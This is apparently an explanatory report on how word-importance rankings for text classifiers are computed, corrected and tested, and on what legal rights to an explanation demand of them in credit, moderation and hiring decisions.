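Removing random words left accuracy between 85 and 90 percent, so all four methods found words that matter. Only one of the six differences between leave-one-out and input marginalisation was statistically significant, and it favoured leave-one-out (p = 0.037). One such result in six comparisons could easily be chance, so the two methods are best treated as equal on this test.

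Human highlights agreed somewhat better with leave-one-out than with input marginalisation on all three datasets. The gap was widest on MultiRC, with F1 scores of 0.23 for leave-one-out and 0.09 for input marginalisation. This is evidence of plausibility only, but it fits the derivation above, since words in long passages are easier to predict and so tend to score near zero under input marginalisation.

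In the weight randomisation test, 62 percent of input marginalisation's scores on SST-2 changed sign when the final layer was randomised, compared with 71 percent of leave-one-out's. Input marginalisation's scores also changed less in size. Passing this test means little, so the result is weak evidence for leave-one-out, but it supports the claim that some of input marginalisation's scores depend more on BERT than on the classifier.

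### Natural words help more when many are missing

Pham and colleagues explain the lack of improvement by noting that deleting one word does little damage anyway. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy the classifiers lost.

| Change to the text | SST | e-SNLI | MultiRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| One token deleted | 3.5 | 4.9 | 1.1 |
| One token replaced by BERT | 2.2 | 4.9 | 0.2 |
| Many tokens deleted, as in LIME | 16.4 | 25.7 | 17.9 |

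On e-SNLI, deleting words and replacing them have the same effect, so the gap left by deletion seems to do almost no harm. This supports the earlier conclusion that Premise 2 is a reasonable approximation for large leave-one-out scores. It is weaker evidence for small scores, because a small shift in the output rarely changes the label.

LIME deletes about half of the words, so natural replacements can help it more. The version with BERT did better than ordinary LIME in every row of the retraining table, by 0.1 to 6.6 points. The largest improvement is suspect because the classifiers retrained on ordinary LIME's deletions became more accurate when the share of deleted words rose from 20 to 30 percent. They may have learned to infer the label from what was missing.

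Even when LIME used BERT, it did better than plain leave-one-out in only three of the six rows. This version also agreed slightly less with human highlights than ordinary LIME did (F1 of 0.557 versus 0.568). Training BERT further on film reviews did not change this. The retraining results are better evidence of faithfulness than agreement with people, but they cover only one dataset of short sentences.

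Natural replacement doesn't change the classifier, so the scores describe the deployed model, but they also depend on the language model that fills the gaps. Suppose one auditor's language model gives "kill" a probability of 0.5 in "Touch my lunch again and I will ___ you", and another's gives it 0.1. Suppose also that the classifier's average output over the other candidates is 0.30 in both cases. The word then scores 0.31 for the first auditor and 0.55 for the second, although the classifier and the message are the same.

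### Training the classifier on texts with gaps

Another approach is to make ablated texts familiar to the classifier by training it on them. Hase and colleagues call their version counterfactual training. For every text in a training batch, they add a copy that keeps a random 5, 10, 20 or 50 percent of the tokens and has the same label as the original.

Hase and colleagues defend keeping a text's original label after the deciding words are removed, even though "good" is then labeled "negative" when it comes from "not good". They argue that the classifier learns from many such copies and should settle on a probability that suits the remaining evidence. If 80 percent of the texts containing "good" are positive, the best output for "good" alone is a probability of about 0.8 for "positive".

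The training cost little accuracy on intact texts:

| Dataset | Standard training | Counterfactual training |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 85.8 | 85.1 |
| BoolQ | 74.2 | 73.8 |
| FEVER | 89.7 | 89.7 |
| Evidence Inference | 58.8 | 57.4 |
| SST-2 | 92.9 | 92.4 |
| MultiRC | 69.0 | 67.8 |

The average loss was 0.7 points. Counterfactual training raised accuracy on ablated SNLI texts by up to 22.9 points. This is strong evidence that the classifiers learned to handle missing tokens, at least when tokens are removed at random.

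However, the words removed according to a good ranking are not random. Hase and colleagues tried using real explanations to choose the missing words in the last round of training. They report that this took a lot of computation and that the test scores were sometimes similar to those of standard classifiers, which suggested that their classifiers had not become as robust. Explaining every training text throughout training could require up to 1,000 times as many runs.

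The new classifiers often had worse explanation scores. LIME's comprehensiveness fell from 52.0 to 36.3 on BoolQ and from 82.2 to 75.3 on SNLI. Random search's comprehensiveness fell on every dataset, by as much as 24 points. Hase and colleagues say this happened because the old scores were too easy to improve, since unfamiliar fragments could push the classifier's confidence close to 0 or 1. They argue that it would be a mistake to prefer a standard classifier because it seems easier to explain.

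This is probably part of the reason, but the training can also change which words a classifier uses, as retraining does in ROAR. A scam classifier that used only "gift" will learn to use "card" as a backup, because some of the training copies lack "gift". Removing "gift" then has little effect on the prediction, so comprehensiveness falls even though nothing is wrong with the explanation or the old test.

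Although some scores got worse after counterfactual training, Integrated Gradients had better sufficiency on all five datasets in the main comparison, and its comprehensiveness on SNLI rose from 34.0 to 43.2. Integrated Gradients doesn't use masked texts to score words, so the training may have brought the tests closer to what the method measures.

If a company trains its classifier this way before deployment, the rankings describe the classifier that makes the decisions, but if it does so afterwards to answer an appeal, they describe a different one. "Gift" and "card" might get equal LIME scores with the new classifier, even though the one that flagged the message never used "card". Hase and colleagues make a similar objection to EVAL-X, a separate model trained only to evaluate explanations, because its results may not be faithful to the model that does the task.

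The results for BERT may not carry over to large language models. When Sridhar and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on exam questions with half the words missing, missingness bias fell on one dataset and rose slightly on another.

### Correcting the logits

Sridhar and colleagues argue that retraining is often unnecessary because missingness bias can be removed at the output. Their method, MCal, leaves the classifier unchanged and passes its logits $z$ through a simple formula:

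$$R(z) = Wz + b$$

The matrix $W$ rescales and mixes the logits, and $b$ adds a constant to each. To find them, a program runs the classifier on many full texts and their ablated versions. It then adjusts $W$ and $b$ until the corrected outputs for the ablated texts match the classifier's labels for the full texts as closely as possible. With four possible labels, there are only 20 numbers to adjust. The error function is convex, so the program can't get stuck in a false minimum. Sridhar and colleagues recommend a separate correction for each share of missing words, such as 10 or 20 percent.

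MCal was tested on two sets of medical exam questions, MedQA and MedMCQA, with Llama-3.1-8B. The table shows missingness bias, averaged over different shares of missing words.

| Repair | MedQA | MedMCQA |
|---|---|---|
| None (a placeholder for each missing word) | 0.161 | 0.189 |
| Deletion instead of a placeholder | 0.150 | 0.259 |
| Retraining on ablated questions | 0.170 | 0.152 |
| Attention mask | 0.027 | 0.140 |
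| MCal | 0.0009 | 0.0090 |

If four answers were equally common, a bias of 0.161 would correspond to one of them rising from 25 to about 51 percent of the model's choices, while a bias of 0.0009 would raise it only to about 27 percent.

Part of this success comes from the separate corrections. According to Sridhar and colleagues, a single correction for all ablated texts usually did worse than retraining. The exam questions may also be an easy case. Their labels are the answer letters, so ablation presumably biases the model toward certain letters, which a fixed adjustment can cancel. By contrast, a threat classifier's output might change a lot when a verb is missing and hardly at all when an adverb is missing. MCal uses only the logits, so it has to correct two ablated texts with the same logits identically, even if one really looks like a threat and the other is just broken.

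Missingness bias also measures only how often each label appears, so reducing it doesn't show that the rankings have improved. Sridhar and colleagues tested the rankings on brain scans, where the regions that LIME and SHAP ranked highest had better sufficiency after the correction. For text, they show examples from GPT-4o mini. In a question about the side effects of cancer drugs, the correction raised the LIME score of "hematuria" (blood in the urine), a typical sign of damage from one of the drugs, and made "suprapubic" less dominant. This makes the explanation more plausible, but Sridhar and colleagues say it still needs checks by medical experts and tests of faithfulness.

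### Correcting the confidence

Decker, Tresp and Buettner propose a more cautious correction in *Improving Perturbation-based Explanations by Understanding the Role of Uncertainty Calibration*. A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 90 percent of the predictions it makes with 90 percent confidence are correct. Their method, ReCalX, divides the logits by a number $T$, called the temperature, that depends on how much of the input is missing:

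$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

A temperature above 1 makes the classifier less confident. Different amounts of ablation require different temperatures, so ReCalX chooses each one by comparing the classifier's outputs on ablated inputs with the correct labels. For one image classifier, a temperature chosen on intact pictures raised the largest calibration error from 0.262 to 0.306, while ReCalX reduced it to 0.008.

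The evidence that this improves explanations comes from experiments on images and tables of data, none of which used a text classifier. On a dataset about electricity prices, removing the three features that ranked highest after the correction and retraining the model raised its error by 33 percent, compared with 24 percent for the top three in the original ranking. The correction also made LIME and SHAP explanations of image classifiers less sensitive to tiny changes in the picture.

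Decker and colleagues also prove a limit on the error that poor calibration can cause in a single explanation. If $\phi$ is the list of $d$ scores, $\phi^*$ is what the scores would be with perfect calibration, and $C$ is the largest calibration error, then with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\frac1d\lVert\phi-\phi^*\rVert^2 \le 2C + \sqrt{8\ln(1/\delta)}$$

This bound on the average squared error is too loose to show that a particular ranking is accurate. For 95 percent certainty, its last term alone is about 4.9, but the error can't exceed 4 because Shapley values on a probability lie between −1 and 1.

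### Whether the corrected model explains the original

Decker and colleagues warn that changing a model's outputs may distort the behaviour being explained, so they allow only corrections that keep the labels in the same order. Dividing by a temperature meets this condition, but it can't remove missingness bias. If missing words push a classifier from "no threat" to "threat", ReCalX can lower the confidence in "threat" but can't change the label back. MCal can change it back because it can reorder the labels, but this also means it may give answers that the original classifier would not have given.

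A correction that keeps the labels in the same order can still distort importance scores. Suppose a fraud filter starts with a logit of −2, adds 6 for "wire", and ignores "the". The correction divides the logit by a temperature, which is 1 for a full message and 2 if any word is missing. The fraud probability is then 0.982 for "the wire" and 0.881 after "the" is deleted. Leave-one-out therefore gives "the" a score of 0.10, and its Shapley value is 0.05, entirely because the temperature changed. MCal can have the same problem when it uses different corrections for different shares of missing words.

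A correction often can't change a leave-one-out ranking when there are two labels. Suppose the logit for "no threat" is fixed at zero, as in the first example of a classifier. MCal then turns the logit $z$ for "threat" into $az + c$. If $a$ is positive, the ablated texts stay in the same order, and so do the words. The table shows how subtracting 0.5 from the logit of every ablated text affects four words in the threat about lunch.

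| Word deleted | Original score | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|
| kill | 0.77 | 0.82 |
| you | 0.21 | 0.32 |
| again | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| lunch | −0.03 | 0.01 |

The correction changes the sign for "lunch" and makes "again" look four times as important, but it doesn't change the order of the words, so it can't fix a ranking that was wrong because one deletion did more damage than another. ReCalX has the same limitation because it applies the same temperature to all the ablated texts. With LIME, Shapley values or more than two labels, however, a correction can change the order.

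Sridhar and colleagues expect developers to deploy the corrected classifier, and they report that it is about as accurate as the original on intact inputs. If it is deployed, its rankings describe the model in use. A company could also keep the original classifier for decisions and use the correction only for explanations. Each score would then compare a real output with an estimate of what the classifier would have decided about the full text. The explanation would omit some of what the classifier does with a damaged message. That may help explain why it flagged an intact message, but only if the correction removed the damage and left the evidence.

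A test with planted cues could show whether LIME ranks those cues higher with MCal or ReCalX than without. For a decision already under dispute, an auditor can at least compute the ranking with and without the correction. If "kill" comes first both times, the correction doesn't change that word's rank. If the rankings differ, the auditor can't tell from that alone which is closer to how the classifier decided.

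## Which conclusions a ranking supports

Whether the reader's conclusion follows from the ranking (premise 6) depends on what the reader wants to know, because each question requires a different comparison.

| Question | What would answer it |
|---|---|
| Would the label change without this word? | The output for this message with the word deleted |
| Does the classifier use a cue it should ignore? | Outputs for many messages, each with and without the cue |
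| What should the writer change? | Outputs for rewordings that keep the writer's meaning |
| Does the classifier treat groups differently? | Outputs for messages that differ only in the group they mention, or error rates for each group |

### The question leave-one-out answers

Leave-one-out shows exactly whether deleting a word changes the decision, because it runs the classifier on the message without that word. If the platform flags anything above 0.5, the message about lunch is no longer flagged when "kill" is deleted, which gives a probability of 0.14, but it is still flagged when "you" is deleted, which gives 0.70. The broken English doesn't matter here, since the question is about the shortened message itself.

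A word's score gives the exact effect of deleting that word only if the program really deletes it. A program that inserts a mask token instead measures the output for a message no user would send. The score also doesn't show how the output would change if the writer deleted a second word, as in the fraud message with interchangeable words, or used "kill" in a different message.

### One score, opposite behaviours

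Shapley values and Integrated Gradients also use the model's outputs for inputs far from the actual one. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that the scores can therefore be no better than guessing for inferring how a model reacts to small changes to the actual input. This result applies to a single fixed model, unlike Caraker and colleagues' theorem about retrained copies.

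The theorem covers every method with two properties. Let $X$ be a random input from the baseline, which is the set of inputs the method compares with the actual input $x$. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the output for $x$ and the average output for the baseline:

$$\sum_j \phi_j = f(x) - E[f(X)]$$

Some models treat features separately, so that $f(x)=\sum_j f_j(x_j)$. A method is linear if, for every such model, it gives each feature $j$ the score that feature would get if $f_j$ were the whole model.

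Bilodeau and colleagues then treat the reader's question as a hypothesis test. An auditor sees only the scores and has to decide between two behaviours, such as the output rising or falling as a feature increases. Specificity is the probability of a correct answer when the first behaviour is the true one, and sensitivity is the same probability for the second. Both are worst cases, taken over all models with that behaviour. An auditor who ignores the scores and flips a coin gets 0.5 for each, and one who always chooses the first behaviour gets 1 and 0. For complete and linear methods and a rich enough class of models, the theorem says that

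$$\text{specificity} + \text{sensitivity} \le 1$$

so the scores guarantee nothing beyond what the auditor could achieve without them.

A spam filter that only counts exclamation marks shows why. The table gives the logit for "spam" in three possible filters.

| Exclamation marks | Filter A | Filter B | Filter C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 1 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
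| 4 | 3 | 1 | 3 |

Suppose the message has three exclamation marks and the baseline is a message with none. Completeness then requires the score to be the logit for three marks minus the logit for none. Filters A and B both get a score of 2, but removing one mark lowers A's logit and raises B's. Filter C gets a score of 0, although it behaves exactly like A for any message with one to four marks.

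An auditor who sees a score of 2 can't tell A from B. If the auditor answers "rising" with probability $p$, the chance of being right is $p$ for A and $1-p$ for B, which add up to 1. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that such a pair exists for any two behaviours in a range near the actual input, assuming that the baseline includes values outside that range and that the models can take simple piecewise linear shapes, as neural networks can. Linearity extends the argument to many features, because each feature's function can be built in the same way.

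This is a worst-case result, so it doesn't show how often the scores mislead people about models anyone would train. Bilodeau and colleagues also calculate an average for one simple family, the curves $ax^2-x$ with $a$ drawn from a standard normal distribution. With a baseline that averages zero and has a moderate spread, the score at $x=1$ has the opposite sign to the local slope more than a quarter of the time. The plain gradient, which uses no baseline, is always right about small enough changes.

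### Experiments on tables and images

Bilodeau and colleagues also tested real networks, ten for each of eight datasets. Five datasets were tables, including credit applications and wine measurements, and three were image collections. For 20 inputs per network, they varied one feature at a time by up to 10 percent of its range in each direction. They then checked how well the scores predicted whether raising the feature would raise the output and whether the output was unusually sensitive to it.

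SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but all the methods were close to guessing on images. The image results are less informative because each feature was a single pixel, and few people need to know what one pixel does. LIME's success on tabular data may not carry over to text, because in these experiments it sampled inputs very close to the original, whereas for text it usually deletes about half of the words.

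### How far the theorem reaches text

None of the experiments used text, and the theorem is stated for continuous features. Embeddings, the numbers that represent each word, are continuous, so the theorem does apply to Integrated Gradients on a text classifier. But in that case it concerns small shifts in those numbers, which no rewording can produce.

Bilodeau and colleagues say that their results extend to discrete features with more than a few possible values, but a word that is only present or absent has two. If the baseline is the text without the word, and the question is what deleting the word does, there is no third value at which the model's behaviour could shift the score. In a classifier that adds up a contribution from each word, the Shapley value equals the effect of deletion exactly. One of the paper's motivating examples also involves two-valued features, since a clinical trial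 either applies an eligibility criterion or doesn't. Researchers had concluded from Shapley values near zero that certain criteria had no effect.

Interactions between words bring the problem back. In a text of $d$ words, the Shapley formula gives the full message a weight of only $1/d$:

$$\phi_i = \frac1d\,a_i + \Big(1-\frac1d\Big)r_i$$

Here $a_i$ is the leave-one-out score and $r_i$ is the word's average effect when other words are missing too. The threat about lunch has nine words, so with $a_i=0.77$ for "kill" and $r_i$ anywhere between −1 and 1, the Shapley value could be anywhere from −0.80 to 0.97. Trained classifiers are unlikely to be that erratic, but there was a milder case in the review "slow, not good", where the two scores for "good" had opposite signs.

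The theorem applies better to questions about replacing a word, since thousands of other words could stand where "kill" does. For the same message with "beat" instead, one classifier might return 0.90 and another 0.10. If both return 0.14 when the word is missing, leave-one-out gives "kill" 0.77 in both, so even the leave-one-out score can't show whether a classifier would flag the same threat if it were worded differently.

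### Asking the classifier directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend settling on a precise question and then running the model on enough inputs to answer it. Suppose someone wants to know whether moving a feature within a range of width $\delta$ ever changes the output by $\varepsilon$ or more. They propose trying $n$ random values in that range and reporting an effect if the output ever changes. If the output can change by at most $L$ per unit of the feature, this never raises a false alarm, and its sensitivity is

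$$1-\Big(1-\frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\Big)^n$$

For $L=1$, $\delta=0.05$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$, five runs detect a real effect 92 percent of the time. Detecting an effect that requires ten features to change together takes roughly 20,000 runs, because random values rarely produce the right combination.

There is no such limit on how much a classifier's output can change from one word to the next, but a sample of edited texts can replace it. Take the student in Kansas who said that software had flagged her for editing an essay containing the words "mental health". To find out whether the software reacts to this phrase, an auditor could collect 500 harmless essays that contain it and make a copy of each with "physical health" instead. Suppose the software flags only the original in $b=60$ pairs, flags only the copy in $c=10$, and treats both versions alike in the other 430. The effect and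 its 95 percent interval are

$$\frac{b-c}{n} = \frac{60-10}{500} = 0.10, \qquad 0.10 \pm \frac{1.96}{n}\sqrt{b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}} = 0.10 \pm 0.032$$

The classifier flags about 10 percentage points more of the harmless essays when they say "mental" instead of "physical", and the data are consistent with any increase from 7 to 13 points. The test takes 1,000 runs of the classifier, as many as some people use for a single LIME explanation. Both versions of each essay read naturally, which avoids most of the problems with ablated texts.

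In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) automated this kind of test for seven language models that made yes-or-no decisions about job, loan and university applicants. For each task, one language model read 30 of the inputs and proposed cues that might matter, and another wrote paired versions of each application. The researchers looked for cues that changed decisions but rarely appeared in the models' written reasoning. In 2,500 loan applications, Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants with a minority religion 3.7 percentage points more often. Gemma 3 27B favoured applicants who seemed proficient in English by 4.8 points and those who wrote formally by 4.4.

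To test their method, Arcuschin and colleagues instructed a model to secretly favour or disfavour certain applicants. The method found 85 percent of these planted preferences and got the direction right each time. However, about a third of the effects they report on the real tasks have 95 percent intervals that include zero, so those effects are less certain than the rest.

### What edited texts can get wrong

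Replacing "mental" with "physical" measures the difference between those two words. Replacing it with "dental" might give a different figure, so an auditor should try several replacements. Edits also tend to change more than one thing. A first name can suggest age and class as well as gender, and making an application informal may also make the applicant seem less competent. Arcuschin and colleagues used a language model to look for such side effects, and it rejected 42 percent of the proposed cues.

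An average can hide effects that cancel out. If 35 essays had changed in each direction, the average effect would be zero, even though the phrase would have decided 70 outcomes. Reporting $b$ and $c$ separately avoids this. An average also can't show whether the phrase decided a particular student's outcome. To find that out, the auditor has to edit that student's essay, and the result applies only to that essay.

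Measuring small effects takes many more pairs. If 7 percent of pairs change, narrowing the interval to one percentage point on either side takes about 2,700 pairs. Arcuschin and colleagues spent about $5,000 across all seven models and three tasks, or $97 for each of the 52 effects they found. A company or a regulator can afford that, but a student would have trouble even getting access to the software.

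### What the writer should change

Someone whose message a classifier has flagged may want to know how to say the same thing without being flagged again. *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (Arora, Pruthi and colleagues, 2021) tested whether explanations help with this. Participants saw hotel reviews that a BERT classifier had labelled genuine or fake, and tried to reverse the label without changing the reviewer's experience of the hotel. For example, they could change "My husband and I" to "we". They practised with explanations and then edited other reviews without them.

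| Explanation during practice | Labels reversed in practice | Labels reversed afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.0% | 12.4% |
| LIME | 14.4% | 7.7% |
| Integrated Gradients | 23.6% | 13.6% |
| Highlights from a simple imitation of BERT | 32.2% | 21.3% |
| The same highlights and a list of 40 telling words | 40.6% | 31.6% |

Integrated Gradients helped people edit the review in front of them, but there is no good evidence that it taught them anything they could use on the next one. The list of words did help afterwards, by an estimated 18.7 points (interval 10.8 to 26.6) in Arora and colleagues' study. The list came from a linear model trained to copy BERT's labels on 13,700 other reviews, so it described how the classifier behaves in general. Such a list is more useful than a ranking for one message to a writer who wants to avoid being flagged again.

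The study also shows that direct querying is not much use to people who don't know which edits to try. Like everyone else in the study, the people who got no explanation could see how the classifier's output changed as they edited, but they still reversed only 15 percent of the labels in practice.

### Whether the classifier treats groups differently

A high score for a word such as "Muslim" does not by itself show unequal treatment. A hate-speech classifier might give a comment a 0.60 probability of being hateful whether it mentions Muslims or Christians, and 0.20 if it mentions neither. Leave-one-out would then give either group's name a score of 0.40, even though the classifier treats the two groups alike.

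Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Fairness and Explainability*, measured unequal treatment by swapping the group mentioned in online comments for another and recording how much the predicted probability changed. Importance scores for the group words identified the most affected comments well. For one language model and comments about race, the half of predictions with the highest gradient scores changed by 5.02 points on average, and the other half by 0.09. Leave-one-out scores also worked well, especially for BERT.

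The scores were less useful for choosing the fairest classifier. Wang and colleagues compared seven versions of each encoder and four ways of prompting each language model, and no explanation method consistently did as well as simply swapping the groups mentioned in a few hundred comments. That comparison favours swapping, because they also used swapping to decide which classifier was fairest. But if the question is how a classifier's decisions change when groups are swapped, there is little reason to estimate the answer from word scores, which often take more computation than swapping.

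Swapping doesn't answer every question about fairness either. When Wang and colleagues trained BERT on extra copies of comments with the groups swapped, the average change from swapping race fell from 3.17 points to 0.50. But the classifier's miss rates for hate speech in comments about black people and comments about white people moved further apart, from a gap of 10.0 points to 18.5. Comments about different groups differ in more than the group's name, so measuring this gap requires correctly labelled comments about each group. Neither word scores nor swap tests did better than chance at predicting which classifiers had the smallest gaps in error rates.

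### Cues nobody suspected

An auditor can test only the cues that someone has thought of. A ranking might suggest others, but the evidence that it does is mixed. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained image classifiers to rely on an irrelevant cue, such as a hospital's tag on an X-ray or a blurred background. They asked 200 people how strongly they would recommend dog-breed classifiers, on a scale from 1 to 5. People who didn't know about the cue gave the classifiers that relied on it a median of 3 when they saw explanations and 4 when they saw none. The explanations made people more doubtful but did not lead them to reject the classifiers. Attribution methods also tended to highlight the cue in classifiers that didn't use it, so a highlighted cue still needs a separate test.

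*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues, more optimistically, that some explanation methods may reveal unknown cues. Words may also be easier to notice than a blurred background. In *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts* (2021), Pezeshkpour, Singh and colleagues collected the top-ranked words from many texts and looked for ones that came up suspiciously often. In a classifier for hateful tweets, this exposed a reliance on punctuation and certain other tokens that nobody had reported before. But in a set of yes-or-no questions, word rankings missed the classifier's reliance on how the question was phrased. The researchers found it by checking which training examples had influenced the answer.

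Pezeshkpour and colleagues recommend checking every suspected cue by editing texts. They tested a known cue this way, using film reviews that contain a rating such as "6/10". Integrated Gradients ranked a number from the rating scale among the top five words in 78 percent of the reviews. But removing the rating changed only 9 percent of the predicted labels, and replacing it with the most extreme opposite rating changed 38 percent. So the rating often ranked high in reviews whose predicted label didn't depend on it.

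Attacks on classifiers also give some support for using rankings this way. Tung and colleagues automated the kind of edits that had changed the labels of their Amazon reviews. The resulting attack succeeded more often than an established attack and needed fewer changes.

Suggestions can also come from a language model that reads the texts without seeing a ranking. Arcuschin and colleagues used this approach and found a preference for Spanish speakers in hiring that an earlier manual audit of the same applications had not covered. When they repeated the search five times on one loan model, they found the preference for proficient English in four runs, so a single search can miss a cue that another would find.

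## What high-stakes decisions demand of an explanation

How reliable a ranking must be depends on who will act on it. Suppose a school's software flags the message about lunch, a staff member reviews the alert, and the student appeals. At least four people may then want an explanation, and they need different things from it.

| User | What they have to decide | What the explanation has to do |
|---|---|---|
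| The person affected | Whether and how to contest the decision | Describe the classifier that made it and show what would have changed the outcome |
| The human reviewer | Whether to uphold the classifier's label | Look different when the classifier is wrong |
| The operator | What to fix | Point to a fault that recurs in other messages |
| The outside auditor | Whether the system is acceptable | Allow a check that doesn't rely on the company's word |

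The student will probably ask why the software flagged the message instead of letting it through. Kumar and colleagues cite research showing that people usually explain an event this way, by contrasting it with something that didn't happen. Shapley values make a different contrast, often with the average output over many texts, which may not match the output for any real message.

According to the same research, people prefer causes that were necessary for an outcome to causes that were merely sufficient. The fraud filter that treats "wire" and "transfer" as interchangeable gives a message with "wire", "transfer" and "urgent" a probability of 0.993. If the bank flags only probabilities above 0.97, deleting "urgent" clears the message by lowering its probability to 0.953, while deleting either of the other words changes nothing. "Urgent" was therefore the only necessary word, but Shapley values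 rank it last. Leave-one-out ranks it first, which misleads an investigator about how the filter works in general but correctly tells the sender why the message was flagged.

An operator can tolerate some false leads, because testing a fix will expose them. But some possible rankings must count as evidence against the model. Kumar and colleagues describe a study of a corporate data science team in which managers judged a model useful as soon as its top features matched their business intuition. When other features looked odd, a data scientist told the managers that models use complex mathematics and may reveal things people don't know. If people accept expected features as confirmation and unexpected ones as discoveries, no ranking can reveal a fault. In another study they cite, many data scientists misunderstood SHAP's output but still used it to decide whether a model was ready for use.

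### What the law requires

An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet, although her credit score was good, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025). European data protection law entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such automated decisions. In February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled on what that phrase means in case C-203/22.

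CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release, says that a company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, clearly enough for the person to understand which of their data it used and how. Handing over an algorithm is not enough. The court suggests that it could be appropriate to tell people how far a change in their data would have led to a different result. If a company considers the information a trade secret, it must give it to the relevant authority or court, which decides how much the person may see.

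The words "actually applied" in effect require faithfulness, so a convincing ranking that misdescribes the classifier would not be enough. The company would also find it hard to defend scores averaged over retrained copies, or taken from an MCal-corrected version that it doesn't use for decisions. Leave-one-out fits the court's suggestion about changes in the data well, because it yields statements such as "Without 'kill', the probability would have been 0.14 and the software would not have flagged your message." A Shapley value doesn't correspond to any particular change. But the leave-one-out table omits the threshold and any other data the system used, such as the sender's earlier messages. Under this judgment, a ranking could be part of an adequate explanation, but probably not all of it.

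The EU's AI Act has a separate right to an explanation. Under AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, people can ask whoever uses a high-risk system for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right covers decisions that people make based on a system's output, so an employer can't avoid it by having someone approve each rejection. It applies to most of the systems listed in the Act's Annex III, which doesn't include ordinary content moderation. Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* explains that the list includes systems used in employment, education and law enforcement.

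It is less clear when this right takes effect. The Act has applied in general since 2 August 2026, but an amendment that summer postponed some parts. Under the new timetable in Holistic AI's *Article 113*, the main duties for Annex III systems, in Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, start on 2 December 2027. The amendment did not postpone Chapter IX, which contains Article 86, so on a literal reading the right has existed since August 2026. But it did postpone the rules that determine which systems count as high-risk.

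A transitional rule further weakens the right to an explanation. Under Article 111, quoted in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, a high-risk system already on the market when Chapter III starts to apply is covered by the Act only if its design later changes significantly. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even without such a change. According to the amendment's recitals, on EUR-Lex, later copies of the same model share the exemption. An employer could therefore buy an unchanged hiring tool in 2029 and arguably have no duty under Article 86 to explain the decision to rejected applicants, as long as the first copy went on sale before December 2027. Data protection law might still entitle them to an explanation.

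A word ranking alone can't meet the requirements of Article 86. An applicant needs to know whether the software rejected the application outright or only moved it down a list, and word scores don't show this. A ranking might help explain the main elements of the decision if someone has tested it. BEUC, the European consumer organisation, argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that the explanation must let people challenge the decision effectively. Learning that "managed" and "2019" ranked highest in a CV would give an applicant very little to challenge.

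Under Article 17 of the EU's Digital Services Act, a platform that removes or restricts a post must give its author a clear and specific statement of reasons. The statement must include the facts the platform relied on, whether it used automated means, which law or rule it thinks the post breaks and why, and how to appeal. A ranking may help identify the relevant part of the post, but it can't explain why the post breaks a rule. The word "kill" raised the probability by 0.77, which helps explain what caused the flag. This doesn't justify the flag, because the classifier could return the same probability for a message that breaks no rule.

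American law comes closer to accepting a ranking. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires lenders to give specific reasons for refusing credit, including when they base the refusal on a text classifier that reads, say, descriptions of an applicant's bank transactions. Under the official commentary on the rules, a lender may choose as reasons the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average applicant. In a linear model, these are the features with the lowest marginal Shapley values, because those values also compare each feature with its average. The lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant.

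That makes the duty easier to meet but the notice less useful. The notice must also give the real reasons. Caraker and colleagues give the example of a lender whose main reason for a refusal could switch between income and debt-to-income ratio when it retrains its model. An applicant who paid off debts in response to one notice could then be refused because of income.

### Rankings for a dementia classifier

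The mismatch between a classifier's accuracy and its rankings can be large in medicine. Ranjbar-Noiey and Parde (2026), in *Behind the [MASK]*, studied classifiers that look for signs of dementia in speech transcripts. The 48 people in the test set, half of whom had dementia, described a standard drawing of children taking cookies. *Behind the [MASK]* compared three versions of BERT, each trained with five random seeds on 213 other transcripts, about half from interviews instead of picture descriptions.

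One version receives the transcript followed by a sentence about the patient's diagnosis with a blank at the end, and the probability of dementia comes from the probabilities it assigns to words in the blank. The second has an ordinary classification head. The third has an ordinary head too but also receives the extra sentence, so comparing it with the second shows whether the wording alone makes a difference.

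Ranjbar-Noiey and Parde used Integrated Gradients to rank the tokens in each transcript, then masked the ones that contributed most to a prediction of dementia, or restored them after masking. If the ranking is faithful, masking should lower the predicted probability of dementia and restoring should raise it. The table shows the results for the top 20 percent of tokens, where positive numbers mean the probability changed in the expected direction.

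| Classifier | Accuracy | Effect of masking | Effect of restoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fills in the blank | 0.829 | 0.006 | −0.035 |
| Ordinary head | 0.808 | 0.014 | 0.081 |
| Ordinary head, with the extra sentence | 0.808 | 0.043 | 0.079 |

The most accurate classifier had the worst rankings. Restoring the words that supposedly pointed to dementia lowered its predicted probability of dementia, with an effect of −0.092 when half of the tokens were restored. The test may be partly at fault, because this classifier learned to predict the diagnosis at a masked position, so masking other words could disrupt its predictions more than those of the other classifiers. But the ordinary classifiers' rankings did not do very well either, since masking a fifth of the tokens lowered the probability by less than 0.05.

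The words themselves would not help a doctor much. Those that counted most towards dementia on average included "reach", "out", "something" and "cookies", most of which are ordinary words for describing the picture. "Uh" counted against dementia, although research has linked such fillers to cognitive impairment. "Okay" counted against it most strongly, with a score of −0.52, but the standard deviation across the five seeds was 0.37.

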